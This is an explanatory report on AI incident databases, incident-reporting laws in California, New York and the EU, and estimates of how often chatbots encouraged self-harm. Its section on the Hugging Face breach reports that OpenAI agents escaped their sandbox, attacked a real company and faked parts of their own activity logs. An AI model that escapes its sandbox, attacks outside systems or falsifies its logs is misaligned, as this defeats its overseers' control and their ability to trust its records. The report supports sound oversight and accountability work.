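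But AIM also contains real incidents that the others miss. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, combined AIM, AIID and AIAAIC, removed hazards and reports in which AI had not contributed to any harm, and merged duplicates. This left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026, of which 2,872 came from AIID and AIAAIC together and 6,129 came only from AIM. At its autumn pace, AIM would have had roughly 17,000 entries at the time, so only about a third of them counted as additional incidents, but that was still more than twice as many as the two hand-curated databases contributed together.

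Language models did most of this sorting too, and they agreed closely with a human coder on a sample of 100 incidents. The resulting count is a better guide than any of the raw totals to how many separate incidents the press has reported, but it excludes incidents missing from all three databases.

### One event in two databases

The PocketOS deletion of April 2026 is in both AIID and AIM. It is incident 1469 in AIID, where Atherton wrote in a summary that a Cursor agent "reportedly" deleted the company's live database. AIM's AI-generated entry lists "significant data loss", although Railway later recovered everything.

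The error arose because AIM's software writes its summary when it adds an event, usually within days, and early reports are often wrong. AIID's editors are slower but can revise an entry when a later source changes the essential facts. AIM is more useful for a quick list of what the press is reporting, but AIID's sources are better for learning how an event turned out, and the company's post-mortem is better still.

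The two records would differ more on a long-running story. AIID has one entry for OpenAI's failure to alert the police before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, dated to the day of the attack. Under its rules, the inquest and the dozens of lawsuits that followed only add sources to that entry. AIM could list each new round of lawsuits separately if its check for similar events failed to match them. For example, it dates New Mexico's suit over Grok's sexual images to December 1, 2026, around the time the state sued. AIID would normally use the date of the first harm, and would use a filing date only if that date was unknown.

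### What counts as one incident?

These differences are partly editorial, but Sidhu and colleagues argue that some of the underlying questions, such as whether to count near misses, have no agreed answer. AIID counts a near miss only if something outside the system prevented the harm. For example, it would include a case where a worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, but usually not one where the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down. This rule excludes thousands of trivial events, but it also means that AIID can't be used to work out how often safeguards succeed. Other high-risk industries collect reports of near misses systematically because they reveal weaknesses before anyone is hurt. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system of this kind for AI.

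Editors also have to decide whether a repeated failure is one incident or many. AIID has a category for *variants*, which are separate events involving the same system, similar causes and similar harm. Editors can still give a repeat its own entry if merging it would hide something important, such as a different victim or official response. Two careful editors could therefore produce different totals from the same events.

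The hardest case to count is one fault that harms many people. In July 2026 Discord's automated moderation reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake over harmless images. AIID has one entry for it, the same as for a scammer's use of an AI-generated picture of one Florida couple's missing puppy. By the estimates described earlier, Grok's image editor produced two to three million sexualised images in under two weeks. AIID has separate entries for some of the victims, including a woman killed in Minneapolis, but instructs editors in its guide not to create one for every image. That is sensible for a library of cases, but it makes the number of entries a very poor guide to the number of people harmed.

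Legal definitions of an incident are narrower than any of these, and most of them leave out near misses.

### What the databases do well

The AI Incident Database is most useful for finding and checking individual cases. Each entry links to its sources, and anyone can download the whole database. Its *Apps and Summaries* page shows how long events took to reach the press and which outlets the reports come from, so researchers can examine some of the database's biases. The Kosovo entries preserve local reporting that would otherwise be hard to find from abroad.

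A large collection can also reveal kinds of harm that no single case would. Using the MIT tool, Booth (2026) reports in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that AIID entries involving deepfake video since 2023 outnumber those for self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation combined. In the batch for May to July 2026, AI-enabled scams had 27 entries and political influence operations had 25, while chatbots' effects on self-harm, delusion or violence had 11, the same number as AI agents and cyberattacks. The lawsuits against chatbot companies have received far more attention than the scams. The proportions reflect what journalists and editors looked for, but a regulator could reasonably take them as a reason to look harder at fraud.

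Other researchers use the records for purposes that don't depend on complete coverage. *The Agent Incident Registry* turns disclosed failures into test scenarios for AI agents, and each scenario needs only one good account of a failure. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) examined how companies, officials and others responded to 962 AIID incidents.

Mengesha and colleagues treat the databases as a lower bound on harm, since the true amount can't be smaller than what has been recorded. This works well for confirmed events and less well for alleged ones. They searched AIID for 2025 cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, and found 12 matching entries. Six concerned individual people, three were safety tests in which nobody was at risk, and three were broader accounts, one of them based on an OpenAI statement about its users. The 12 entries represented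 from about 10,000 to 110,000 conversations, depending on how the researchers' software read the broader accounts.

### What never becomes an entry

All four records depend heavily on the press. The AI Incident Database's *Initial Collection Methodology* calls its contents "public incidents", meaning those that drew enough attention for journalists or researchers to write about them. Journalists now write more about AI, which Atherton told Booth explains part of the rise in AIID's numbers. Journalists also tend to describe what victims saw. When a scam runs on Facebook, the article usually names Meta rather than the tool that made the fake video, which helps explain why the developer is unknown in more than a third of AIID's incidents since 2023.

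Even public events are often missing from AIID. By October 2026, Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions involving AI-invented material held more cases than AIID had for all kinds of AI harm combined. Judges publish their decisions, so a systematic search can find them. Few other kinds of harm are as easy to find, and AIID may be missing an even larger share of those.

Some incidents are added to databases long after they happen. Alice Carrier, a web developer in Montreal, died by suicide in July 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT in which OpenAI allegedly failed to intervene. AIID added her case between May and July 2026, about a year later, so anyone using AIID to count chatbot-linked deaths at the end of 2025 would have missed it. The most recent months in such a database will therefore usually look safer than they were.

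Gradual harm is harder to record than sudden harm, whenever it occurs. Simon Mylius, who helped to build the MIT tool, told Booth that losses of privacy, the erosion of rights and misinformation are less obvious in a single incident but add up to significant harm. The databases' definitions reinforce this bias. AIAAIC requires incidents to be sudden, and AIID classes a study that finds a harmful pattern without identifiable events as an "issue", not an incident. If heavy chatbot use made millions of people slightly lonelier, neither database would obviously count this as an incident.

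The largest gap is probably in what happens privately between a person and a chatbot. For example, the GPT-5.4 answers that broke OpenAI's rules on self-harm are in the company's logs, and an outsider learns of one only if the user, a relative, a court or OpenAI makes it public. Many of these answers may have done no harm, but no one can tell from the databases. A company's own monitors also miss some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents.

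Companies rarely report their own AI incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues examined 1,901 incidents involving companies that file with the US securities regulator and found that the companies themselves had reported fewer than 2 per cent. AIID has invited developers to respond to its entries, but very few have. In *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, presented at a NIST workshop in May 2026, Turri (2026) proposed a federal repository with mandatory first-hand reports, which investigators could check, and an anonymous channel for engineers and whistleblowers.

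## What must companies report to governments?

Some governments already require the first-hand incident reports that Turri proposed, but only for a narrow class of events. The EU has required them from developers of the most capable models since August 2025, and California has since January 2026. New York will require them from January 1, 2027. The American laws cover only extreme events, which excludes most of the harm documented so far.

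### California and New York

California's SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident", according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025):

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
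- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer or user loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

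The report can be very short. It must include a date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a brief description and whether the developer was using the model internally. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The public can't obtain either kind of document through a records request.

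From January 1, 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report with anonymised incident totals. It does not appear to have published any figures yet. Its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where developers and members of the public can report incidents, but gives no count. At a hearing in August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A first total of zero could mean either that no incidents qualified or that companies did not report those that did.

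New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same four definitions of an incident as California's law. An earlier version set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, according to Sidhu and colleagues. The main difference between the two laws is the deadline. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) gives a developer 72 hours to report after it decides that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The second condition makes it harder to delay a report by prolonging an internal investigation.

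New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The reporting duty also covers smaller developers, but the penalty clause mentions only large ones. Illinois has passed a law that defines an incident the same way and also takes effect in January.

### The European Union

The EU has two reporting duties, and both use the term "serious incident". The term covers an incident that "directly or indirectly" leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. This definition is far broader than California's, since one death is enough.

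Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies to companies that provide high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions. General-purpose chatbots are not normally high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, has postponed the main rules for high-risk systems until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 73 will have little practical effect until those rules apply.

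Article 55 matters more for chatbots and agents. It requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the EU AI Office "without undue delay". The Code of Practice sets deadlines for these reports and adds one for serious cybersecurity breaches. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in another way that they meet the act's requirements. The AI Office has been able to enforce Article 55 since August 2026, and it does not appear to have published any totals either.

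### California's law on companion chatbots

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Their operators must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, they must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish data from the reports. Operators must state how many times they referred users to a crisis service and describe their procedures, but they need not report deaths.

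A rise in referrals will be hard to interpret because it could mean that more users are in distress, that the chatbot has become better at recognising them, or that it has more users. The count also omits users who should have received a referral but did not.

| Duty | Who reports | Deadline | Recipient | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | National authorities | No automatic publication |
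| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No automatic publication |
| SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour duty, the police or another suitable authority | Anonymised annual totals from 2027 |
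| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers of frontier models that are developed, deployed or operating in New York | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | New office in the Department of Financial Services; for the 24-hour duty, the police or another suitable authority | Anonymised annual totals from 2028 |
| SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Annually from July 2027 | Office of Suicide Prevention | Data on the office's website |

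### Would four known events have qualified?

The table below applies each trigger to a known event as if the law had been in force and had covered the company and place involved. It omits Article 73 because none of the four events clearly involved a high-risk system. Several answers are uncertain because no court has interpreted these definitions.

| Event | EU rules for general-purpose models | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | SB 243 |
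|---|---|---|---|
| A suicide after long chatbot use | Probably: "directly or indirectly" leads to a death | Almost certainly not: one death, and no loss of control in the ordinary sense | No incident report; any crisis referrals would count towards the annual total |
| The Tumbler Ridge attack | Possibly, but only after the deaths | Almost certainly not: fewer than 50 people killed or seriously injured, and no loss of control | No: the annual report concerns suicide |
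| The Grok images | Probably: breach of obligations protecting fundamental rights | No: no physical injury or $1 billion in property damage | No |
| The Hugging Face breach | Possibly: a serious cybersecurity breach | Unclear: depends on "materially increased catastrophic risk" | No |

Under the EU rules, a company must report a suicide once it finds a reasonable likelihood that its model was involved, so the duty depends on the company's own judgement. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death, and a company that took this view of every case might never report one. That position is difficult to defend when the logs show a chatbot discussing suicide methods with the user, because the duty also covers harm that a model causes "indirectly". It is also unclear whether Article 55 covers deaths outside Europe, where most of the known cases occurred.

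A court would be unlikely to find a "loss of control" under SB 53 when a chatbot breaks its developer's rules on suicide, because the act's other provisions concern models that evade oversight or attack computer systems. A lawyer could still argue that the act applies, since it does not define the phrase.

None of these laws would have required OpenAI to warn the police about Jesse Van Rootselaar in June 2025. The EU duty begins only after someone has suffered harm. California's 24-hour rule applies only to critical safety incidents, which do not include a user describing violence to a chatbot. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act, another EU law, comes closer because it requires hosting services to inform the authorities promptly if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life, including one that is likely to happen. It is unsettled whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service.

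What must be reported about Grok depends partly on whether its image editor counts as part of a general-purpose model. If it does, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations is likely, given the scale of the abuse and the number of women affected. In the United States, the clearest duty is to report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearing house. This duty is much older than any AI law, and X and xAI have made many such reports.

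### The dispute over the Hugging Face breach

Nobody died or was injured in the Hugging Face breach, so only SB 53's clause on deception could apply. Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined that clause in July in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report.

They thought the models might have deceived OpenAI, but public accounts did not yet show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR later found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. This makes deception much easier to establish.

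The law's exception for evaluations covers only those designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but that test was designed to measure hacking skill. Arnold and Llerena point out that an attack on a real company was not, to their knowledge, an expected part of it.

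The remaining requirement is that the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest to satisfy, because the breach caused limited financial harm and fell far short of mass injury or a billion dollars in damage. One could answer that the act's list of catastrophic risks includes unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade control, and that the breach involved both. This reading seems reasonable, though not obvious.

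The state has taken the narrower view. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law is not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. A court could disagree, but companies are likely to follow the agency's reading in the meantime.

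In Europe, the code's category for serious cybersecurity breaches includes cyberattacks, and one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already public. It is less clear whether the rules cover the unreleased research model, or whether stolen code and hijacked servers amount to "serious harm to property". If the five-day deadline ran from July 20, when OpenAI connected its agents to the breach, a report would have been due by July 25. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on July 21, so that deadline would not have made it disclose sooner. A duty to report would have mattered more in late May, when an OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet, but by then there had been no harm that any of these laws clearly covers.

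State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it.

### A study of compliance

In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (May 2026), Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz tried to measure how often companies meet such duties. They started with 1,365 entries in the AI Incident Database and kept those from 2020 to 2026 that concerned the governance of deployed systems. They removed scams, deliberate misuse, copyright disputes and similar cases, which left 480 incidents.

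Software then searched the reports on each incident for signs that a company had met nine requirements in the EU AI Act, the EU's data protection law (GDPR) and a voluntary framework from NIST. For example, it counted words such as "recall" or "suspension" as evidence that a company had withdrawn a system.

In 77.1 per cent of incidents, the study found no evidence of the monitoring that the EU AI Act requires. Among the incidents it judged serious enough to need a report under Article 73, it found no sign of a report in 82.9 per cent. Companies were better at reacting. They recalled, suspended or removed the system in 57.5 per cent of incidents, mostly after outsiders had exposed the harm. Companies' own monitoring uncovered only 24 of the 480 incidents.

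These figures are a poor measure of how often companies break the law. News reports rarely mention a company's internal monitoring or its confidential reports to regulators, so a company that did everything required could still appear non-compliant. The researchers usually counted missing evidence as non-compliance under the EU AI Act, but as "insufficient evidence" under the GDPR, which was the finding for 92.2 per cent of the relevant incidents. They also appear to have applied the EU's monitoring rule to all 480 incidents, although it covers only high-risk systems on the European market and was not in force for most of the period.

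The study found that companies met the EU monitoring rule at least partly in 87.5 per cent of the 24 incidents they detected themselves, compared with 5.3 per cent of the others. This comparison is partly circular, because the software counted how an incident came to light as one of the signs of monitoring. Mumtaz and colleagues warn that the group of 24 is small and that companies which detect their own failures may be better run in other ways. They also acknowledge that the database probably misses incidents that companies found and fixed privately.

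Outsiders such as journalists, users and researchers exposed 95 per cent of the incidents in this public record. Establishing how many more the companies found themselves would require regulators' confidential files.

### How other industries get people to report

In American aviation, reporting can protect the person who reports. Pilots and others can voluntarily report problems, including their own mistakes, to NASA, which removes their names. The aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents, which operators must report separately. NASA is easier to trust than a regulator because it has no power to punish anyone. Engineers at AI companies have no equivalent, although California protects some employees who report catastrophic risks.

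Drug companies in the United States have less choice about what to report. They must report a serious and unexpected adverse event within 15 days of learning of it, whether or not they think the drug caused it. This avoids the difficulty with suicides under the EU AI Act, because a company can't leave out a death by disputing the cause. A similar rule for chatbots could require companies to report whenever they learn that a user died by suicide after discussing it with the chatbot, and leave investigators to determine the cause.

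Even so, most side effects go unreported, largely because doctors and patients don't have to report them. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found a median under-reporting rate of 94 per cent. Drug regulators therefore use reports to look for side effects that appear unusually often with one drug, not to count injuries. They then check what they find against health records or insurance claims, which also show how many people took the drug.

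The reporting rules for automated driving are the closest precedent for AI products. Since 2021 the US road safety regulator has ordered carmakers and operators to report certain crashes if an automated driving or advanced driver-assistance system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. The company does not have to decide whether the system was at fault. The regulator publishes the crash data, whereas SB 53 and the RAISE Act allow incident data to be published only as anonymised totals. The regulator warns that companies whose cars transmit detailed crash data will report more crashes than those that rely on drivers to tell them, and that the figures do not account for the distance driven.

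AI companies would have the same problem. A company that monitors its chatbot closely would report more incidents than one that does not, so a table of reports by company could make the more careful company look worse. Regulators could reduce this effect by also asking each company how many conversations its chatbot has and how the company monitors them.

### Evidence from lawsuits and official orders

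For now, much of the detailed evidence comes from legal proceedings. The Raines' complaint revealed how often OpenAI's software had flagged their son's messages, and a federal judge released most of the Tumbler Ridge chat logs over the company's objections. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots. California's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI over a series of incidents involving its models (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, 2026). He sued the company on November 16, alleging that its products lack adequate safeguards (Holtzclaw, *'Autonomous' Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*, 2026).

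Governments can use legal orders to obtain information that a voluntary investigation leaves out. METR and Redwood Research examined the Hugging Face breach with OpenAI's permission and agreed not to investigate how well the company's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had responded. Their access covered the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, but OpenAI had noticed unusual activity in May, and a government can subpoena records from that month.

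But lawsuits are slow, and they cover only harm that somebody knows about and can afford to take to court. A settlement can also end the search for evidence, as Garcia's with Character.AI did. Regulators' orders can cover a whole industry, but the companies' answers often stay confidential.

### The case against wider duties

Regulators could not read every report if the law required a separate one for each failure. If each of OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users received ten answers a week, at GPT-5.4's rate of 3.7 self-harm violations per 100,000 answers, OpenAI alone would file about 444,000 reports a week on self-harm. Many would concern answers that did no harm.

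More reports do not necessarily give investigators more usable information. According to Oregon, most of xAI's reports of suspected child exploitation initially lacked the information investigators needed. Sidhu and colleagues note that reporting burdens both companies and authorities, especially if people have to review each report. They also give the opposing argument, that harms which look trivial individually can be serious in aggregate.

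Companies also worry about legal exposure. A report written within 72 hours may contain mistakes, and a plaintiff's lawyer could later try to obtain it and treat it as an admission. California and New York reduce this risk by exempting the reports from public records requests and letting developers amend them. New York's act also creates no right for individuals to sue, and it lets a developer argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. SB 243 gives companies less protection, because people harmed by a violation can sue the operator.

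A badly designed reporting duty could discourage companies from looking for problems. Arnold and Llerena give the example of a law that requires a company to report the findings of its risk assessments but sets no minimum standard for those assessments. The easiest way to comply would be to assess less. Arnold and Llerena suggest setting a minimum standard, letting companies report some findings in aggregate, and asking for only a brief notice while staff are still dealing with an incident.

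These objections are strong against a duty to file a detailed report on every failure, but much weaker against the current American thresholds, because almost no incidents qualify and a four-item form takes a company very little effort. Arnold and Llerena would use short reports for a wide range of events, including unexpected behaviour and security failures that have not yet hurt anyone, and reserve longer ones for the most serious. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) also conclude that California needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They describe SB 53 as a first step meant to produce evidence for later laws.

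For common failures, annual totals would be more useful than individual reports. A company could state how many conversations it had in total, how many its software flagged for self-harm or violence, how many of those a person read, and how many led to action. OpenAI's deployment research shows that the company can already measure some of these rates, and it could publish them without identifying any users.

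## How large are the harms, and are they growing faster than use?

No AI company appears to publish yearly totals of this kind, so outsiders have to estimate them from partial figures. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, in about 2.4 million American conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The total number of American conversations about suicide and self-harm grew faster, from about 4 million to 12 million, so the estimated share with such responses fell. The falling share is plausible, but the totals depend on test scores that OpenAI warns do not represent ordinary use.

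### What a rising count mixes together

The number of recorded incidents depends on how much people use a product (the *exposure*), how often a use leads to harm (the *harm rate*), and how much of the harm anyone reports:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm rate × share reported

| Invented numbers | Conversations | Harm rate | Harmful conversations | Share reported | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
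| Year 1 | 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 2 per cent | 20 |
| Year 2 | 3 million | 1 in 2,000 | 1,500 | 4 per cent | 60 |

In this example recorded incidents triple, although harm rises by only half and each conversation becomes half as dangerous.

Usually, only a small share of harms is reported. Mengesha and colleagues list six hurdles between a harm and a database entry, from somebody noticing the harm to the report being accepted into the database. If half of the cases that reached each hurdle cleared it, one in 64 would become an entry.

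Mengesha and colleagues borrow their method from epidemiology, which compares cases of a disease with the number of people exposed to it. They also compare two periods, and give the change between them more weight than the total for either. If a source misses 98 per cent of cases in both years, it records only a fiftieth of the true number, but its trend is still right. This only works if the source misses the same share each year, and rising press attention to AI may have reduced the share missed.

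### From a question to a trajectory

The method starts with a question that always has four parts, abbreviated SORT: the *subject* (the group exposed to a danger), the *opportunity* (how the group is exposed), the *risk event* (the harm to be counted) and the *timeframe* (the period in which the harms are counted). For suicide, the subject is conversations between US users and chatbots, and the opportunity is that the user seeks support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event is that the chatbot encourages these or fails to discourage them, and the timeframe is a calendar year. A researcher who cared mainly about teenagers would need a different question and might get a different answer.

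The analyst then estimates harm and exposure for each period from the best evidence available. Tier 1 evidence comes directly from an authoritative source, such as a register of vehicle crashes. Tier 2 combines partial sources, and Tier 3 relies on a range from experts. If that range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts cannot agree, the analyst gives no estimate. The analyst bases confidence in the result on the weakest estimate.

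Two trends then place the question in one of four categories:

| | Harm rate falling | Harm rate rising |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rising | Mitigating: keep watching in case safeguards fail | Escalating: act urgently |
| Exposure falling | Receding: further action may be unnecessary | Concentrating: protect the people still exposed |

If either trend is too flat or uncertain, the question is *unclassifiable*. The categories describe only direction. A "mitigating" harm can still grow in total, as this one did from 2024 to 2025, and a "receding" one can still injure many people.

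### The estimate for suicide and self-harm

Incident databases were almost no help with this question. Mengesha and colleagues found 77 matching entries for 2025 in the OECD's monitor, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general stories. They therefore used company data.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It put possible signs of psychosis or mania at 0.07 per cent and possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT at 0.15 per cent, with some overlap between the groups. If the share with signs of suicidal planning or intent had stayed the same until September 2026, when ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, it would have amounted to about 1.8 million people.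 These estimates cover people who show signs of distress and do not measure how many people ChatGPT harmed.

Mengesha and colleagues estimated the number of Americans using any chatbot each week from ChatGPT's worldwide audience, its share of web traffic to AI services, and the share of its users who live in the United States (about 18 per cent). Their estimate rises from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. If 0.15 per cent of these people each have one relevant conversation a week, the number of such conversations rises from roughly 51,000 a week to 365,000 over the same period.

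They then estimated the share of those conversations in which the chatbot gave an undesired reply, using OpenAI's tests of several models on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. They assumed 60 per cent until July 2025, while GPT-4o was the default; 20 per cent for August and September, after GPT-5 replaced it; and 8 per cent from October, after an update to GPT-5.

| Period | Relevant US conversations | Assumed share with an undesired reply | Conversations with an undesired reply |
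|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4 million | 60 per cent | 2.4 million |
| January to July 2025 | 5.4 million | 60 per cent | 3.2 million |
| August and September 2025 | 2.5 million | 20 per cent | 0.5 million |
| October to December 2025 | 4.4 million | 8 per cent | 0.4 million |
| All of 2025 | 12 million | 33 per cent | 4 million |

The yearly totals are from the paper. The split within 2025 assumes that the number of users rose steadily from about 72 million in January, and its parts add up to slightly more than the rounded totals.

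Exposure tripled while harm grew by a factor of about 1.7. The harm rate therefore fell from 0.60 to 0.33, or to about 0.55 of its earlier level. (The paper prints the division upside down, as 3/1.7, but its result is right.)

To allow for error, the paper assumes that the true harm in each year is probably between half and twice the estimate, and that the true exposure is probably within a factor of 1.5 of its estimate. A computer draws many sets of random values within these ranges and classifies each set. By the paper's formula, about 82 per cent of the sets show a falling harm rate and 14 per cent a rising one. The method then moves some of this weight to "unclassifiable" because the direction of the trend is uncertain. The final weights are 58.6 per cent mitigating, 31.6 per cent unclassifiable and 9.8 per cent escalating.

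Those weights depend on error margins that Mengesha and colleagues describe as rough estimates. With those margins, the harm rate in 2025 could have been anywhere from a fifth of to about 1.7 times the 2024 rate.

### The improvement that the yearly totals hide

Under the paper's assumptions, harm peaked in July 2025, at about 640,000 undesired replies, and fell to about 235,000 in August, when GPT-5 came out. By December the number was about 126,000, slightly below the figure for January 2024, even though seven times as many Americans were using chatbots.

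The annual comparison therefore makes total harm appear to be still rising when it had probably begun to fall. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier treats a spike followed by a reversal as steady change. Monthly figures would avoid this problem. But the real fall was probably less abrupt than the calculation implies, because some users could still choose an older model after August.

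### How much depends on the test scores?

Estimated harm is estimated exposure multiplied by the assumed share of undesired replies. Dividing harm by exposure to get the harm rate therefore removes most of the effect of the user numbers and leaves an average of the three assumed shares. The finding that chatbots became safer thus depends almost entirely on OpenAI's tests.

OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to make its models fail, and it wrote that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". The error rates in ordinary use may be much lower. The trend could still be right if difficult and ordinary conversations improve together, but they may not. In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, OpenAI's difficult prompts were little better than chance at predicting the direction of large changes in real use.

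OpenAI's test results also differ on how much the October update helped. The post reported that 77 per cent of the previous GPT-5's answers and 91 per cent of the updated version's met OpenAI's standards. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same day, gave results for another set of hard conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), published sixteen days later, gave new scores for the same two versions.

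| Company test | Failures, August 2025 version | Failures, October 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| October post: suicide and self-harm | 23 per cent | 9 per cent |
| October addendum: self-harm intent | 12.6 per cent | 6.7 per cent |
| October addendum: self-harm instructions | 19.5 per cent | 11.0 per cent |
| November addendum: self-harm intent | 10.7 per cent | 10.7 per cent |
| November addendum: self-harm instructions | 14.2 per cent | 5.7 per cent |

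The post counts any answer that falls short of the desired behaviour, while the addenda count only answers that break OpenAI's rules, so their failure rates should differ. But both addenda report a test of self-harm intent, and the failure rate nearly halves in one and stays the same in the other. Evidently, small changes in how a company builds or grades its tests can erase an improvement that an outsider would treat as established.

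The least certain failure rate is the 60 per cent for GPT-4o, which applies to all of 2024 and most of 2025. OpenAI gave some of its figures for that model in relative terms or in charts, so Mengesha and colleagues had to infer the number. Results for the longer conversations in the GPT-5 system card implied a much lower rate, 26.5 per cent. Clinicians recruited by OpenAI judged that the October model gave 52 per cent fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, a smaller improvement than the 87 per cent reduction implied by a fall from 60 to 8 per cent.

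| Assumption about undesired replies | 2024 | 2025 | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the paper | 2.4 million | 4 million | 0.60 to 0.33 |
| GPT-4o's share was 26.5 per cent | 1.1 million | 2.3 million | 0.27 to 0.19 |
| The share fell by only 52 per cent after July 2025 | 2.4 million | 5.2 million | 0.60 to 0.42 |

The harm rate falls in all three cases, which is some reassurance that the direction is right. But in the last case, if the paper's error margins stayed the same, the weight on "mitigating" would drop to about a third and the weight on "unclassifiable" would rise to about 55 per cent.

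### Evidence from real use

OpenAI also measured the October update in ordinary conversations. It estimated that answers about suicide and self-harm fell short of its standards 65 per cent less often than with the August version, which fits the assumed fall from 20 to 8 per cent. The company published no equivalent figure for the larger change from GPT-4o to GPT-5.

Combining two of OpenAI's measurements gives another rough check. In October 2025 the company found explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts in 0.05 per cent of messages, or 50 in every 100,000. If all of GPT-5.4's self-harm violations, 3.7 in every 100,000 answers, were replies to such messages, about 7 per cent of the messages received a bad answer, close to the 8 per cent assumed for late 2025.

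The agreement may be partly luck, since the two measurements used different models, dates and definitions. The 7 per cent is also a rate per answer, while the paper counts conversations. If a conversation contained ten answers, each with an independent 7 per cent chance of being bad, about half of such conversations would contain at least one bad answer. Real failures tend to cluster, so the true share would probably be lower than half, but the paper's estimate could be too low as well as too high.

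The 0.15 per cent figure is also uncertain. OpenAI called it an initial estimate that could change materially, and Mengesha and colleagues applied this single measurement to all 24 months. It counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, so it may be too low for their question, which also covers people who have suicidal thoughts but no plan. False alarms could make it too high. If the software wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, those users would make up a third of the 0.15 per cent.

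### Can ChatGPT stand in for every chatbot?

Mengesha and colleagues applied OpenAI's figures to every company. That was a larger assumption in 2025 than in 2024, because OpenAI's share of chatbot users fell from around 80 per cent to around 60 per cent. They also had no comparable data for services where people talk to invented characters. Character.AI had only 45 million monthly users in 2025, but such services are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with their users.

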